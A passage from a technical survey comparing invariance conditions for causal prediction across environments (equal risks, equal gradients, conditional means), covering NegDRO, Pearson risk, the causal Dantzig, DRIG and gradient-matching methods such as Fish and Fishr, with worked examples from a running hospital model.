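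The training environments give only a few risks, so estimating a quantile requires assuming a shape for their distribution. If the distribution is normal, the α-quantile is the average risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is zero at α = 0.5 and grows without limit as α approaches 1. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the solution then approaches the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is equal across the training environments, if such a predictor exists. They prove a similar result for a more flexible estimate of the distribution.

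The objective resembles that of V-REx, but it penalises the standard deviation rather than the variance, so it can make the risks exactly equal before α reaches 1. With hospitals A and B, this happens at α = 0.88. From that value on, the method selects (1, 1/6) or (2/3, 1/6), the same non-causal predictors as before. The probability may mean little when there are few environments. Two risks provide almost no information about the 88th percentile of a distribution, so the figure comes almost entirely from the assumed normal shape.

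### NegDRO: negative weights on the environments

For linear models with additive interventions on the covariates, *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the environments have to differ before equal risk leaves only the causal predictor. Its method is called negative weight distributionally robust optimisation (NegDRO).

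Let d be the difference between a predictor's coefficients and the causal ones. Under additive interventions, the risk is the sum of the variance of the noise in Y, a term linear in d, and a term quadratic in d. Only the quadratic term changes between environments, and it grows with the size of the disturbances. This remains true with latent confounding, as long as the confounding does not change. In the earlier example where the noise terms of X1 and Y have a covariance of 0.5, the regression slope of Y on X1 differs between the hospitals, but the causal predictor still has a risk of 1 in both. Risk invariance can therefore hold when conditional mean invariance fails.

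The identification condition requires two separate groups of environments and some choice of weights for averaging within each group. For every linear combination of the covariates' disturbances, the weighted average of its mean square must be larger in the first group than in the second. With the same weights, the average risk is then also larger in the first group unless d is zero, so only the causal predictor can have equal risk across environments.

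Two environments are enough for any number of covariates if one has larger disturbances than the other in every direction. Hospitals A and D satisfy this condition, since both v and w are larger in D. A and B do not, but adding C helps, because v and w, averaged over A and B, are both larger than in C. An analyst does not need to know which environments belong to which group.

Wang and colleagues describe the condition as nearly necessary. They prove it necessary when each environment disturbs at most one covariate, but it is not necessary in general. Suppose that three hospitals add disturbances to X1 and X2. The disturbances have variances of 2 and 2 in the first hospital, 3 and 1 in the second, and 2 and 2 in the third. They are correlated only in the third, with a covariance of 1. The variances sum to 4 in every hospital, so no average can be larger than another in every direction, and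 the condition fails. Yet the causal predictor is the only one with equal risk in all three.

#### The objective and its convergence

NegDRO minimises the largest weighted sum of the risks, where the weights must sum to one and may be as low as −γ. Group distributionally robust optimisation is the case γ = 0. With two environments, the objective equals

larger risk + γ · (larger risk − smaller risk),

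so a larger γ puts more pressure on the risks to be equal. Krueger and colleagues had already proposed the same objective as an alternative to V-REx. The new parts are the identification condition and a guarantee for the optimisation.

With hospitals A and D, NegDRO gives X2 a weight of 1/(7 + 2γ) and X1 the rest. The weight on X2 falls from 0.14 at γ = 0 to 0.02 at γ = 20, so the solution approaches the causal predictor. With A and B, the solution is (1, 1/6) or (2/3, 1/6) for every γ above 1/3.

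Negative weights make the objective nonconvex, which normally means that gradient descent can stop at a poor local solution. Wang and colleagues prove that this does not happen under their identification condition. Any point where the gradient is close to zero must be close to the causal parameter if γ is large. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Compute the risk in each environment and find the weights that make the weighted sum largest, with a small penalty that keeps the weights from jumping.
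2. Move the coefficients a short distance in the direction that lowers this weighted sum.

For a fixed degree of difference between the environments, the estimation error after T steps with m environments and p covariates is at most of order

1/(γm) + T^(−1/4) + (p/n)^(1/4),

where n is the smallest number of observations in any environment. The method never has to search through subsets of covariates. This does not contradict the proof by Gu and colleagues that finding invariant subsets is NP-hard, because NegDRO assumes additive interventions and disturbances that are larger in every direction.

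The drawback is that the error shrinks slowly with more data, at order n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many observations, compared with four times as many in ordinary regression. This happens because the risks differ only by the square of d. Near the causal predictor, a small mistake in the coefficients therefore hardly changes the difference between the risks, and sampling error can easily hide that change. In simulations, Wang and colleagues saw the error shrink at about this rate. They leave open whether another efficient algorithm could reach the usual rate.

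Another comparison used systems with 5 to 120 covariates and a 30-minute time limit. EILLS was more accurate than NegDRO with up to 20 covariates, but it exceeded the limit at 25. Invariant causal prediction exceeded it at 20. NegDRO's estimates stayed close to the causal parameter at every size.

#### When some covariates are never disturbed

The condition is demanding because the environments must disturb every covariate, even those unrelated to Y. Wang and colleagues relax this by relying on the lowest equal risk, as Eastwood and colleagues do. The averaged disturbances in one group must still be at least as large in every direction, but they only have to be strictly larger for the direct children of Y. This relaxed version also requires that the model have no latent confounding and that the disturbances to the children be uncorrelated with those to the other covariates.

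Hospitals A and C satisfy the relaxed condition. Every predictor with b2 = 0 has the same risk in both hospitals, and minimising the risk among these predictors selects the slope from regressing Y on X1. In the confounding example, this slope is 1.5 instead of the causal 1. The finite-sample guarantee is also weaker here. The part of the error that depends on the sample size is of order n^(−1/8), so halving it would take 256 times as many observations.

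#### Does NegDRO need less than gradient matching?

Wang and colleagues say that their assumptions are weaker than those of methods that match gradients across environments. Hospitals A and B are a counterexample, because matching gradients across them identifies (1, 0), but NegDRO selects a predictor that relies on X2.

Under additive interventions, the difference between two environments' risks is a pure quadratic in d, so if the gradients are equal at some predictor, the risks are equal there too. But a predictor can have equal risks without equal gradients. Therefore, whenever NegDRO's main condition leaves only the causal predictor, requiring equal gradients in all environments does too.

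The claim has more merit when some covariates are undisturbed. From A and C, requiring equal gradients gives only b2 = 0, while NegDRO also gives b1 = 1. But NegDRO gets b1 by minimising the risk as a final step, which could be added to gradient matching too.

It can still matter in practice, because existing gradient methods lack this step. Wang and colleagues simulated four covariates in two environments with 10,000 observations each. The second environment strongly disturbed the only child of Y. When it did not disturb the other three covariates, or disturbed them with a variance of only 0.01, two gradient methods missed the causal parameter and NegDRO came close to it. When the variance was 0.25, all three methods worked.

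### Counts and yes-or-no outcomes: Pearson risk

Equal squared error is an unrealistic requirement for many outcomes because their variance depends on their mean. Suppose Y is a patient's number of hospital visits and follows a Poisson distribution with mean e^X1. The variance of a Poisson variable equals its mean, so the number of visits is harder to predict for patients with a higher expected number. If X1 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v, the squared error of the causal predictor is 1.65 when v = 1 and 7.39 when v = 4.

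*Causal generalized linear models via Pearson risk invariance* (Polinelli, Vinciotti and Wit, 2024) solves this problem by dividing each squared error by the variance that the model predicts for that case. The average of this ratio is the Pearson risk. In generalised linear models, which include Poisson regression for counts and logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, the variance of Y given its causes is a known function of the mean times a constant called the dispersion. The causal predictor's Pearson risk therefore equals the dispersion, whatever the distribution of the covariates.

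For Poisson and logistic regression, the dispersion is always 1, so the analyst knows in advance what the causal predictor's Pearson risk should be and can check it in a single environment. In hospital A of the running system, only the regression on X1 alone has an error variance of 1. If we knew that the noise in Y has variance 1, data from A would be enough to pick out X1. Without knowing the noise variance, we need a second hospital to see which error variance stays the same.

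Many coefficient vectors can have a Pearson risk of 1, so Polinelli and colleagues add a second requirement, that the coefficients are the best fit for the covariates they use. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fit the model by maximum likelihood on every subset of the covariates.
2. Keep the subsets whose Pearson risk does not differ significantly from the known dispersion.
3. Among these, choose the one with the best Bayesian information criterion, which rewards good fit and penalises extra covariates.

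The last step removes covariates that add no information once the direct causes are known.

With counts, the test can detect both kinds of mistake. Leaving out a cause makes the counts more variable than a Poisson model predicts. In the example with v = 1, a model without X1 has a Pearson risk of 3.8. Including an effect of Y usually makes the counts less variable than the model predicts, so the Pearson risk falls below 1. In 100 simulated data sets with 1,000 observations, seven covariates and two true causes, the full search found the correct model 91% of the time. A stepwise search was about five times faster but generally less accurate.

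Knowing the dispersion removes the need for a second environment, but requires a strong assumption about the model. An unobserved cause of Y that is unrelated to the covariates is harmless in a linear system, but in a Poisson model it makes the counts more variable than the model allows, so the true set of observed causes fails the test. If the dispersion is unknown, the method again needs several environments to find a value that stays the same across them.

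Yes-or-no outcomes raise a more basic difficulty, which the uniqueness theorem of Polinelli and colleagues does not seem to handle. The variance of such an outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes, so any model that gives the correct probabilities for its covariates has a Pearson risk of 1, whether or not they are causes. Suppose Y is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, the log odds of illness are X1, and a test result X2 equals Y plus Gaussian noise of variance w. The log odds given both covariates are X1 + (X2 − 0.5)/w, which is exactly a logistic regression. The set {X1, X2} therefore passes the test for every value of v and w, and the third step selects it over {X1} because it predicts better. For yes-or-no outcomes, one environment can exclude a set of covariates only if the logistic model has the wrong shape for that set.

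Polinelli and colleagues tested the logistic version on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a known causal structure. The outcome was whether an infrared sensor's reading exceeded a threshold. The method searched all 512 subsets of nine covariates and correctly selected the red and green settings of the light source, but it missed the blue setting and wrongly included three readings of visible light. Polinelli and colleagues think these readings substituted for the blue setting and compensated for the model's imperfect functional form.

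## Equal gradients: from the causal Dantzig to gradient matching in neural networks

A linear predictor has one risk in each environment, and that risk has a partial derivative for each coefficient, so comparing gradients gives more conditions than comparing risks. Full gradient invariance requires the gradient of the risk with respect to all the predictor's parameters to be the same in every environment.

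With squared loss, the derivative for a covariate's coefficient is −2 times the average product of that covariate and the residual (Y minus the prediction). The gradients are therefore equal across environments exactly when each covariate's average product with the residual is the same in every environment. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017) introduced the condition in this form in *Causal Dantzig* and called it inner-product invariance.

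The average products can be nonzero, whereas EILLS requires them to be zero for the covariates it keeps. The condition can therefore still hold under latent confounding, which makes the causal predictor's residual correlated with a cause of Y, as long as this correlation contributes the same amount to the average products in every environment.

### Deriving the causal Dantzig

Write b for the list of coefficients and X for the list of covariates. Setting the average products equal in hospitals A and B and collecting the terms that contain b gives

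(E_B[XXᵀ] − E_A[XXᵀ]) · b = E_B[XY] − E_A[XY].

If the matrix on the left is invertible, exactly one b solves this equation. The causal Dantzig estimator replaces the expectations with sample averages and solves for b. Ordinary least squares uses the same formula, but with the moments of a single data set instead of the differences.

In the running system, A has v = 1 and w = 4, and B has v = 4 and w = 1. The average products are as follows.

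| Average product | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 · X1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| X1 · X2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| X2 · X2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| X1 · Y | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| X2 · Y | 2 | 5 | 3 |

With coefficients a for X1 and b for X2, the two equations are

- 3a + 3b = 3
- 3a + 0b = 3

The solution is (1, 0), the causal parameter. Unlike NegDRO, the causal Dantzig only needs the difference between the moments to be invertible.

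Now let the noise terms of X1 and Y have a covariance of 0.5, as in the earlier confounding example. The average product of X1 and Y becomes 1.5 in A and 4.5 in B, and three of the other products change too. Each product changes by the same amount in both hospitals, so the last column of the table stays the same and the answer is still (1, 0).

### What the estimator assumes

Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume a linear system whose equations are the same in every environment. Each environment may add a disturbance to the covariates' noise but not to Y's, and the disturbance must be uncorrelated with the existing noise. The noise terms can depend on one another, which allows for latent confounders, and variables can affect each other in cycles.

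These assumptions keep the covariance between the covariates' noise and the noise in Y constant, so the causal parameter satisfies the condition. To establish uniqueness, Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that the data include an undisturbed environment and that the disturbances are not linearly dependent within an environment. The causal parameter is then identifiable if and only if every covariate is disturbed in at least one environment. Hospitals A, B and C meet this requirement. A and B are enough to identify the parameter even without C, so an undisturbed environment is not always necessary.

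If some covariates are undisturbed, many predictors have equal gradients. With hospitals B and C, which differ only in v, these are all the predictors with a + b = 1. Their residuals don't contain X1, so the residuals keep the same distribution in any hospital that differs from B and C only in its patients' exposures. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove more generally that the distribution of the residual stays the same in a new environment that disturbs only covariates that some training environment also disturbed.

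The estimator also tolerates measurement error. Suppose both hospitals record exposure with an independent error of variance 1. Regressing Y on the recorded exposure gives a slope of 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B, because the error biases the slope towards zero. The error adds the same amount to the second moment of X1 in both hospitals, so it cancels in the subtraction and the causal Dantzig still gives 1. This slope is the effect of changing the exposure, but it does not give the best predictions in either hospital. Its mean squared error is 2 in both, whereas the hospitals' own regressions reach 1.5 and 1.8.

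Errors in recording the outcome leave the average products unchanged as long as the errors are independent of everything else, even if they differ between hospitals.

A change in severity itself, however, also affects the test result X2. If the noise in Y has variance 1 in A and 4 in B, the average product of X2 and the causal predictor's residual is also 1 in A and 4 in B. The two equations become 3a + 3b = 3 and 3a + 3b = 6, so no linear predictor has equal gradients.

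### Comparison with instrumental variables, and estimation

Economists often handle confounding with an instrumental variable, which shifts a covariate but has no other connection to the outcome. The hospital label could serve as one. With one covariate and two hospitals, the method divides the difference in mean outcome by the difference in mean covariate. Both differences are zero in the running system, so the ratio is undefined. The method also needs at least as many instruments as covariates. The causal Dantzig instead uses differences in second moments, which can reflect changes in variance as well as in means, and two environments can be enough for any number of covariates.

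Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with three covariates and a hidden variable that affects Y and two of the covariates. In the second environment, the variance of each covariate's own noise rises from 1 to 4, while all means stay the same. With 1,000 observations per environment, the estimates were −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03 for true coefficients of 0, 1 and 0. The estimator is approximately normal in large samples, so confidence intervals can be computed.

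Solving one linear system avoids the search over subsets of covariates, but the estimates become erratic when some disturbances are weak and the matrix is close to singular. For these cases, and for data with more covariates than observations, Rothenhäusler and colleagues add a regularised version that allows a small mismatch between the two sides of the equation and picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. The causal Dantzig is named after the Dantzig selector, an earlier regression method that works the same way on a single data set.

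With more than two environments, an analyst can pool them into two groups or compare each environment with the average of the others. Pooling gives more precise moment estimates if the environments in a group are similar, but it can average away strong disturbances that occur in only a few of them.

### When an environment alters an effect of the outcome

The assumption that every covariate keeps its equation is easy to overlook, because invariant causal prediction does not need it. Suppose hospital B reports the test on a reversed scale, so that X2 = Y + noise in A and X2 = −Y + noise in B, with v and w as before. The distribution of Y given X1 is still the same in both hospitals, and the causal predictor still has a risk of 1 in each.

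Its gradients are no longer equal. X2 now has an average product of 1 with the noise in Y in hospital A and −1 in hospital B, so the gradient at (1, 0) is (0, −2) in A and (0, 2) in B. The differences between the moments give

- 3a − 5b = 3
- −5a + 0b = −7

and the only solution is (1.4, 0.24).

This predictor is worse than the causal one even on the training data, with an error of 1.22 in A and 1.70 in B. Its gradient is (1.28, 1.68) in both hospitals, so lowering both coefficients slightly would improve the predictions in both. Pooled least squares happens to return (1, 0), because the relation between X2 and the noise in Y cancels when the hospitals have equal weight. Matching the gradients would therefore move the coefficients away from their correct values.

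The error depends on how the equation changes. If the test in hospital B breaks and always reports 10, the causal Dantzig gives about (1.00, −0.01), because the large shift in X2 dominates the differences and forces its coefficient towards zero. If the broken test always reports 0, it gives (1.05, 0.16).

Changing a cause can also break the condition when there is latent confounding. If hospital B sets its patients' exposure from outside, X1 is no longer correlated with the noise in Y there, but it still is in hospital A. Without confounding, such an intervention does not break the condition.

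### DRIG: matching the gradients on average

Shen and colleagues relax the condition in a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). Averaged gradient invariance requires only that the weighted average of the gradients in all environments equals the gradient in a reference environment. DRIG takes as its reference the environment where the predictor has the lowest risk, and it minimises

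reference risk + γ · (weighted average risk − reference risk).

With γ = 0, this is least squares in the reference environment, and with γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows without limit, the term in brackets dominates. Its derivative is zero at its minimum, which is exactly averaged gradient invariance.

The main results of Shen and colleagues assume that the noise in one environment has a second-moment matrix no larger than those of the others in any direction. Every predictor then has its lowest risk in that environment, so it is always the reference. Hospital C, with v = w = 1, is the reference for A and B. With equal weights on the three hospitals, DRIG gives X1 a coefficient of (1 + γ)/(2 + γ) and X2 a coefficient of 1/(2 + γ). The coefficients are (0.5, 0.5) at γ = 0 and approach those of the causal predictor as γ grows.

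This assumption fails without C, since A has less variation in exposure and B has the more precise test. For two equally weighted environments, the bracketed term is half the absolute difference between the risks. DRIG then penalises unequal risks, as NegDRO does, and for every γ above about 2.7 it selects (1, 0.17) or (0.67, 0.17). Shen and colleagues show that DRIG converges to the causal Dantzig with two environments, but this holds only if one is a proper reference.

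#### Why averaging is weaker

With two environments and a fixed reference, the average of the gradients equals the reference gradient only if the two gradients are equal. With three or more, differences can cancel. Take a single covariate X1, with Y = X1 + noise, and three hospitals with equal weights:

- The reference hospital has variance 1 for both X1 and the noise in Y, and they are uncorrelated.
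- The other two hospitals have variance 2 for both, with a covariance of 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other.

At the causal coefficient of 1, the gradients are 0, −1 and 1. They are not equal, but their average is 0, the same as in the reference. The causal Dantzig would estimate the coefficient as 1.5 and 0.5 when applied to the reference and one other hospital at a time, whereas averaging over all three hospitals gives 1.

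The weaker condition lets in no more wrong predictors if Y is undisturbed and the disturbances only add to the reference noise. The difference between each environment's moment matrix and that of the reference is then positive semidefinite, so differences at a wrong predictor cannot cancel in the average. In other cases averaging loses information, because it leaves one equation per covariate however many environments there are.

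#### The limit and its bias

Shen and colleagues prove that, as γ grows without limit, DRIG selects the predictor with the lowest reference risk among those that satisfy averaged gradient invariance. This matters when some covariates receive no disturbance. With hospitals A and C, every predictor with b = 0 satisfies the condition, so the causal Dantzig has no unique solution. DRIG approaches (1, 0), because 1 is the best coefficient for X1 in hospital C. With hospitals B and C, DRIG stays at (0.5, 0.5), the best predictor in C on the line a + b = 1.

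If the environments disturb the covariates in every direction, only one predictor qualifies. Shen and colleagues give its distance from the causal parameter as

bias = M⁻¹ · (C_x · L_xy + C_xy · L_y).

All the quantities except the C terms measure how far the weighted average over the environments exceeds the reference:

- M is the increase in the covariates' second moments.
- L_xy is the increase in the covariance between the covariates' noise and the noise in Y.
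- L_y is the increase in the variance of the noise in Y.
- C_x and C_xy are the total effects on the covariates of their own noise and of the noise in Y.

The expression in brackets is therefore the extra covariance between the covariates and the noise in Y. It is zero if no environment disturbs Y or a latent variable that affects it. It is also zero if the environments disturb Y independently of the covariates and Y affects none of them, because L_xy and C_xy are then both zero.

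In the running system, Y has an effect, X2. If hospital C is the reference and a second hospital has v and w both equal to 4 and a noise variance of 2 in Y, the limit is (0.75, 0.25). In general, the bias in the coefficient of X2 is u/(u + z), where u is the extra variance in the noise of Y and z is the extra variance in the noise of X2. Raising w from 4 to 31 reduces the bias from 0.25 to about 0.03, so strong disturbances to the covariates can offset the bias caused by weak disturbances to the outcome.

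Disturbing a latent confounder also biases the estimated coefficients of causes. Suppose exposure, X1, is the only covariate, and an unrecorded trait that raises both exposure and severity varies more in the second hospital. This adds 1 to the variance of each noise term and 1 to their covariance. If a separate disturbance adds 3 to the variance of exposure, the estimate converges to 1.25 instead of 1.

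Shen and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for systems with many covariates and few latent variables. The bias shrinks as the disturbances to the covariates grow relative to those on the latent variables and the outcome. The result requires each latent variable to affect many covariates, the disturbances to the covariates to be strong enough, and the causal effects among the observed variables to be small.

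#### Estimation

DRIG's objective is convex for γ ≥ 1 when there is a proper reference environment, so gradient descent finds its minimum. At a fixed γ, the estimation error is of order √(p/n), where p is the number of covariates and n is the size of the smallest sample. This rate is faster than NegDRO's because gradients differ in proportion to the error in the coefficients rather than its square, which makes small errors easier to detect.

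### From coefficients to network weights

Several methods for training neural networks compare gradients with respect to the weights across environments. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) proposed inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), which penalises the variance of the gradients across environments. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fish, which rewards large inner products between the environments' gradients. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) measures the variance of single-example gradients within each environment and matches these variances across environments. The AND-mask, from *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020), updates a weight only if its gradient has the same sign across environments.

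These methods look alike but impose different conditions, as the running system shows. In the table, "solution" means that the penalty is zero (IGA and Fishr), the objective is at its minimum (Fish), or training stops (AND-mask).

| Method | What it compares | Is (1, 0) a solution for A and B? | Is it a solution if B reverses the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | average gradients | yes | no |
| Fish | inner products of average gradients | no | no |
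| Fishr | variances of single-example gradients | no | no |
| AND-mask | signs of average gradients | no | yes |

#### IGA

IGA's penalty is zero exactly when the gradients are equal, so for linear models with squared loss it expresses the same condition as the causal Dantzig. It also has the same weakness, which appears in an example that Koyama and Yamaguchi analyse. In this example, X1 and all the noise terms have variance 1, Y = X1 + noise, and X2 = e·Y + noise, where e differs between environments. Equal gradients force the coefficients to be (2, 0) instead of (1, 0).

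The reason is that, when X2 has coefficient zero, the average product of X2 and the residual is now e times the average product of Y and the residual. This can be the same for every e only if the residual is uncorrelated with Y. The coefficient of X1 must then be 2, which is the variance of Y divided by the covariance of Y and X1.

IGA corrects the mistake by measuring the loss after one gradient step. At (2, 0) the gradient is (2, 0) in every environment, so a step of half its length leads to (1, 0), which is also where the step size that minimises the loss leads. The correction works here because (2, 0) differs from (1, 0) only in scale. With hospital A and the reversed test in hospital B, a step from (1.4, 0.24) with the best step size ends at about (1.20, −0.02), not (1, 0).

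An error in a predictor's scale does not affect its classification accuracy, which may help explain good results on coloured digits. In the two-bit model of Kamath and colleagues, with shape wrong 25% of the time, 2·X1 is the only linear predictor with equal gradients under squared loss, but it always gives the same class as the invariant predictor, 0.5·X1. Under cross-entropy, no logistic predictor based on shape alone has equal gradients in this model.

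Koyama and Yamaguchi report a worst-environment accuracy of 62% on the coloured digits, compared with 59% for IRM and 17% for ERM. They had to compute each gradient on the full data set, because the sampling noise in small batches distorts the variance between environments, so they could not apply IGA to larger image collections.

They prove a theorem about invariant features, not about the gradient penalty. A predictor based on such features minimises the worst-case risk if every environment has a modified version in which the other inputs add no information about Y. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the modified version could be a studio picture with the same light and an empty background. The argument from invariant features to equal gradients relies on approximations for small step sizes.

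Equal gradients are also less informative about a network than about a linear model. Shi and colleagues point out that if the ERM solution is optimal in every training environment, all its gradients are zero, so it also minimises IGA's objective. A large network that fits all its training data can meet this condition even if it relies on backgrounds. A network that has learned nothing can also have equal gradients. If it has one hidden layer, no intercepts and an activation function that is zero at zero, then setting all its weights to zero makes its gradient zero in every environment.

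*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) proves that, in a certain family of environments, predictors with a strong form of causal invariance have equal cross-entropy gradients, which establishes validity within that family. For the converse, the paper offers only the expectation that matching gradients will encourage causal invariance, so uniqueness remains open.

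#### Fish

Fish is based on the idea that if two environments' gradients point in similar directions, a small step that helps in one also helps in the other. Its objective is the average loss minus γ times the average inner product between pairs of gradients. Encouraging a large inner product differs from requiring equal gradients, because the inner product also grows when both gradients get longer.

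In hospitals A and B, this makes the objective unbounded for γ above about 0.04. Far from every good predictor, both gradients are long and roughly parallel, so the reward outweighs the extra loss. At γ = 0.025, the minimum exists but is close to pooled least squares, with a coefficient of 0.27 on X2 instead of 0.29. Shi and colleagues normalise the inner product in their linear example to avoid exploding gradients.

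Computing the derivative of the inner product directly requires second derivatives of the loss, which is expensive for large networks. Fish approximates it as follows:

1. Make a copy of the network.
2. Train the copy on one batch from each environment in turn, in random order.
3. Move the original network part of the way towards the copy.

The order matters because each gradient depends on the steps before it. A step of size α on environment i changes the gradient for environment j by about −α times the matrix of second derivatives of j's loss times the gradient for i. Averaged over both orders, these changes push the copy in the direction that increases the inner product. Shi and colleagues prove that this approximation becomes exact in direction as α approaches zero. Their theorem does not address which predictor the algorithm's objective selects.

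The linear example used to test Fish has one stable binary feature and three spurious ones. ERM reached 97% accuracy in training and 57% in a new environment, while Fish reached 93% in both. But Fish learned weights of 0.4 for the stable feature and 0.2 for each of two spurious features, so it reduced the reliance on spurious features without eliminating it.

#### Fishr

Fishr uses the variance of the gradients instead of their average. For each weight, it computes the variance of the gradient over the examples in each environment and penalises differences between these variances across environments. Shen and colleagues group Fishr with IGA under one formula, but IGA uses the variance between environments, while Fishr uses the variance within each one.

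The causal predictor may not satisfy Fishr's condition, even under additive interventions. In the running system, at coefficients (1, 0), the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to the coefficient of X1 is −2·X1·noise. Its variance is 4v, which is 4 in hospital A and 16 in hospital B. The condition fails because exposure varies more in B, even though the relation between exposure and severity is the same in both hospitals.

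Fishr is closer to risk invariance. With squared loss, the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the intercept is −2 times the residual. If the residual has mean zero, the variance of this gradient is four times the mean squared error. Ramé and colleagues prove that this component of Fishr matches squared errors across environments, as V-REx does for its own loss. They describe the rest of the penalty as a version of V-REx that adapts to the features.

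They also want the risk to have a similar shape around the trained weights in every environment, so that a small change in the weights does not lower the risk in one environment while greatly raising it in another. The matrix of second derivatives describes this shape, and Fishr approximates its diagonal with the gradient variances. On the coloured digits, the gradient variances and the diagonal were almost proportional, with a cosine similarity above 0.996. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that theory supports the approximation only under strong assumptions. This part of the argument does not apply to linear regression, where the second derivatives depend only on the covariates, so no choice of coefficients can make them match across environments.

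Fishr reached 71% accuracy on the coloured digits when the colours were reversed, compared with 67% for V-REx, 66% for IRM and 14% for ERM. All the methods used settings tuned for IRM. Across seven image datasets, Fishr averaged 70.8% and ERM 68.7%, but most of the difference came from the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, Fishr averaged 71.1% and ERM 70.5%, and the experimenters tuned both methods on data from the test environment. These results support Fishr as a training technique, but they do not show that it finds causal features.

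#### The AND-mask and its successors

Averaging gradients across environments can produce a network that combines separate patterns, each useful in only some environments. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* compares this to a logical "or". The AND-mask instead sets a component of the gradient to zero unless its sign is the same in enough environments. The mask is a rule for updating weights and does not define a property the final predictor must have.

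The rule moves away from the causal predictor when applied to A and B. At (1, 0), the derivative for X2 is −2 in both hospitals. The signs match, so training increases the coefficient of X2. The derivatives for X1 always have the same sign in both hospitals, which pushes a + b towards 1. On that line, the derivative for X2 is 2(5b − 1) in A and 2(2b − 1) in B. The signs differ when b is between 0.2 and 0.5, so training stops between the two hospitals' least-squares solutions.

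The rule works in the reversed test. Starting from zero, the derivative for X2 is −4 in A and 10 in B, so the mask blocks it while the coefficient of X1 grows to 1. The AND-mask therefore blocks spurious features that help in one environment and hurt in another, but not those that help in every environment by different amounts. The causal Dantzig handles that second case under additive interventions.

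*SAND-mask* (2021) also gives more weight to components whose gradients agree more closely in size. This partly addresses a practical problem with the AND-mask, which can leave a network stuck in regions where too few components pass. SAND-mask would not keep the causal predictor in place with A and B, because the gradients there agree in size as well as sign.

#### Gradient matching since 2025

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, apply a smoother mask to language models. They train a small model on reasoning written by a larger one. They create groups of problems with the same logical structure but set in mathematics, medicine, law and science, and treat these four subjects as environments. Their method is also called IGA but differs from Koyama and Yamaguchi's. It multiplies each component of the average gradient by exp(−τV), where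 V is that component's variance across the subjects and τ controls the strength of the mask.

On one reasoning benchmark, this raised accuracy on unfamiliar problems from 65.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 79.4%, while the best competing method reached 73.2%. Cheng and colleagues also prove a tighter bound on the error in new environments than the one for ERM, and their bound improves as the number of subjects grows. The theorem does not identify which predictor the method learns.

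The mask affects the path of training more than where it ends. Since exp(−τV) is never zero, the masked gradient vanishes only where the average gradient does. In a linear model, gradient descent with this mask would still end at pooled least squares, though it could take a long time to get there. When a large network stops training early, the path can matter a great deal, so this is compatible with the gains that Cheng and colleagues report. The method's designers also built the environments to share the same logic, an advantage that hospital data lack.

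Some recent work on gradient matching does not compare environments. *Domain-Generalization to Improve Learning in Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2025) uses the term for aligning the gradient of a loss with the gradient of the same loss after a small perturbation. This favours weights around which the loss changes smoothly, but it makes no comparison that could separate causes from effects.

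## Which condition is weakest: the assumptions compared

Three research groups each describe their own assumptions as weaker than their competitors'. Shen and colleagues say this of averaged gradient invariance, Wang and colleagues of equal risks, and Fan and colleagues of equal conditional means. However, Shen and colleagues compare validity, meaning the settings in which the causal predictor satisfies each condition, whereas the other two groups mostly compare uniqueness, meaning how much the environments must differ before a condition excludes every other predictor.

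### Which conditions imply which

If the outcome Y has the same distribution given some covariates in every environment, it also has the same mean given those covariates, but the converse need not hold. Patel's method compares conditional distributions using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values of the outcome are, and the choice of kernel determines which condition it checks. With a Gaussian kernel, the method compares the whole distribution. With a linear kernel, which multiplies the two values, it compares only the mean. With a kernel that always equals zero, it compares nothing, so every set of covariates passes.

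Equal conditional means make one predictor optimal in every environment if the model class contains the conditional mean function. In an example from Bai and colleagues, Y = Z³, which no straight line can represent, so the best slope for a linear model differs between environments. The converse, that a shared optimal predictor implies equal conditional means, requires an unrestricted classifier. Kamath and colleagues prove that restricting the classifier to be linear admits additional predictors.

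Full gradient invariance implies the averaged version, because the weighted average of identical gradients is that same gradient.

Equal risk does not follow from any of the other conditions. When the noise in Y depends on Y's causes, the conditional distribution can be the same in every environment while the risks differ. Gradients can also be equal while the risks differ. If X1 is the only covariate and the noise in Y has variance 1 in one hospital and 4 in the other, the gradient at the causal predictor is zero in both, but the risks are 1 and 4.

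Equal gradients do not follow from the other conditions either. Reversing the scale of the test in one hospital changes the gradient at the causal predictor but leaves the conditional distribution and the risk the same. The predictor (1, 1/6) has equal risk in the original hospitals A and B, but its gradient is (0.33, 0) in A and (1.33, 0) in B.

Extra assumptions restore some of these links:

- Equal conditional distributions imply equal risk if the variance of the error does not depend on the covariates. Wang and colleagues state the implication without this qualification.
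- Equal gradients imply equal risk if the environments only add disturbances to the covariates.
- Equal conditional means imply equal gradients if the predictor uses every covariate. The error then averages zero at every value of the covariates, so all the derivatives are zero. If the predictor leaves some covariates out, their derivatives can differ between environments.

Gradient invariance also depends on how the predictor is parameterised. Patel proves that a one-to-one transformation of the features leaves conditional distribution invariance unchanged, and a predictor's risk depends only on its outputs, but its gradients can change even when its outputs do not. Suppose a program stores each coefficient b as the square of a parameter, b = θ². The derivative with respect to θ is 2θ times the derivative with respect to b, so it is zero whenever θ is zero. With the reversed test, the causal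 predictor (1, 0) now has equal gradients, although it did not before, and so does the zero predictor. Two neural networks that make identical predictions can therefore differ in whether they satisfy the condition, because many sets of weights produce the same function.

### The comparison by Shen and colleagues

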